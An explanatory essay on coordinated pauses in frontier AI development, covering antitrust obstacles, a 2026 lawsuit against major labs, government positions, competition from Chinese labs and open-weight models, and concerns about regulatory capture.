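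*Response to coordinated pausing*, a reply on LessWrong, objected that the proposal left important feasibility questions unsolved, and that developers afraid of falling behind would need a clearer explanation of why pausing was worth what they would lose. That was a fair criticism in 2023. The incidents of 2026 have made the case for pausing easier to explain, but a lab that pauses would still lose as much as before.

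### The problem with competition law

In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they treat a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal without hearing any justification. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, since rival companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

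Commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties would make a pause hold, but they also create the legal risk because they help to prove that an agreement exists. A lab that pauses by itself is fairly safe from a legal case of this kind because it has no agreement with anyone.

Labs might argue that the pause protects the public. Felstead doubts this would work, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which had said that competing on price would endanger public safety. A court might see catastrophic AI risks differently. But even a lab that eventually won could face years of litigation, the threat of triple damages, and separate cases from state attorneys general, so a lab's lawyers could reasonably advise against joining the pause.

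On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

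Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs also cite the July employees' letter as a sign that the coordination began earlier. The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which companies replace individual responsibility with collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for an exemption.

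The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove an agreement from an essay and three public replies, because general support for a slowdown doesn't commit anyone to a date or a limit. For the same reason, outsiders can learn very little from these statements about what the companies will do. If the labs turned them into a precise plan, people would have more reason to believe the labs, but the plaintiffs would also have a better case.

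### Whether the government will help

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate safety talks between labs, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal rules but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. He was probably right about evaluators, internal tests and unilateral delays, but labs may need an exemption for a binding agreement on how fast to build new models.

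The Trump administration has offered little encouragement for a coordinated slowdown. In April, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space globally" but didn't want companies to share information or collaborate unlawfully, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In September, President Trump rejected calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow them to slow down together. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

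Trump signed an accord with six AI companies at the end of September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company can adopt these measures without agreeing with the others on a pace, but the measures could still make a later pause easier to check.

Felstead suggests two ways to reduce the legal risk. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have been reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and could explain when courts should weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it automatically. Congress could go further and require labs to stop at certain thresholds, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. That would make the pause mandatory, whereas an antitrust waiver would still leave each lab to decide whether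 to join.

### Chinese labs and open models

Even if every American lab joined a pause, Chinese labs might not. Amodei gives this as one reason he opposes stopping AI development altogether, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The Trump administration has argued that international AI governance would put the United States at a disadvantage to China, though The Next Web suggested in July that the administration might be softening this position.

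Competition from China is a weaker argument against short pauses than it sounds. By Amodei's own estimate, American labs are closer to one another than to Chinese labs, so a lab that pauses for two months has more to fear from its American rivals. China becomes the main obstacle only if the American labs agree to slow down together or the pause lasts most of a year.

Slower American labs would also leave Chinese ones less to copy, as Lifland and colleagues argue. Suppose a Chinese lab is six months behind and moving as fast as the American leader, with 40% of its speed coming from its own research and 60% from copying. Suppose also that copying slows in proportion as the gap closes. If the leader then halves its speed, the gap *G* changes each month by

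0.5 − 0.4 − 0.1*G*

After a year, the leader has made as much progress as it used to make in six months, and the Chinese lab has made about nine and a half months' worth. The gap has shrunk from six months to two and a half. If none of the Chinese lab's speed had come from copying, it would have caught up. If only 20% had, the gap would have shrunk to about one month.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the argument. Because Chinese labs copy American ones, a slowdown in America also slows China, so the American lead shrinks, though by less than critics fear. How much less depends heavily on how much Chinese labs gain from copying, which their own staff are best placed to know.

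Amodei wants to protect the lead by keeping export controls on chips while seeking cooperation with China on safety. He welcomed the White House's hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline falls far short of an agreed pause, but it might help either country learn that the other has had a scare, which is when a joint slowdown would be easiest to negotiate.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create a further difficulty. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a developer restricts access to a dangerous model after it fails a test, but it can't do this once people have their own copies. They would therefore bar participating labs from releasing the weights of frontier models. A developer that makes its money from open models would have little reason to join on those terms.

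Open models also give closed labs an argument for continuing. If an open model will soon have a dangerous ability anyway, a lab can claim that holding back its own model protects nobody. That may be true of abilities open models already have, but it is a poor reason to build something more capable. Open models have generally been some months behind the best closed ones, so a pause at the frontier still delays when anyone gets the most dangerous abilities. It also gives open-model developers less to learn from.

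### Would a slowdown mainly help the leading labs?

Critics suspect that the large labs want a slowdown to protect themselves from competition, a form of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, believes that AI could "kill us all" but doesn't want safety left to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies.

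There is good reason to be suspicious of an agreement among labs to spend less on training, because it would work like a cartel whatever their motives. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, and each lab spends partly because the others do. If they all spent less, they could save billions without losing customers to one another.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years, even when this led to accusations of regulatory capture. He asked for a narrow waiver, and he wants laws that would bind his own company too. Felstead also thinks people are right to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. He would allow coordination only through a narrow mechanism, with conditions to keep it from covering for ordinary collusion. Law360 described a broad exemption, which is harder to defend.

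Whether a slowdown protects the leading labs from competition depends largely on which companies it covers. If it applies only to models above the present frontier, smaller companies have time to catch up, so it would be a poor way for the leaders to protect their position. If it freezes every company at its current level, or requires safety work that only the largest companies can afford, the leaders keep their advantage. Regulators could limit the harm to competition by exempting smaller developers until they approach the frontier, and by forbidding the labs to discuss prices or customers.

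The danger may be real even if the labs share a financial interest in pausing. That interest may even make a joint pause more stable, because a lab is more likely to keep a promise that saves it money. The labs would have much less reason to continue the pause once one of them thought it could win the whole market by leaving.
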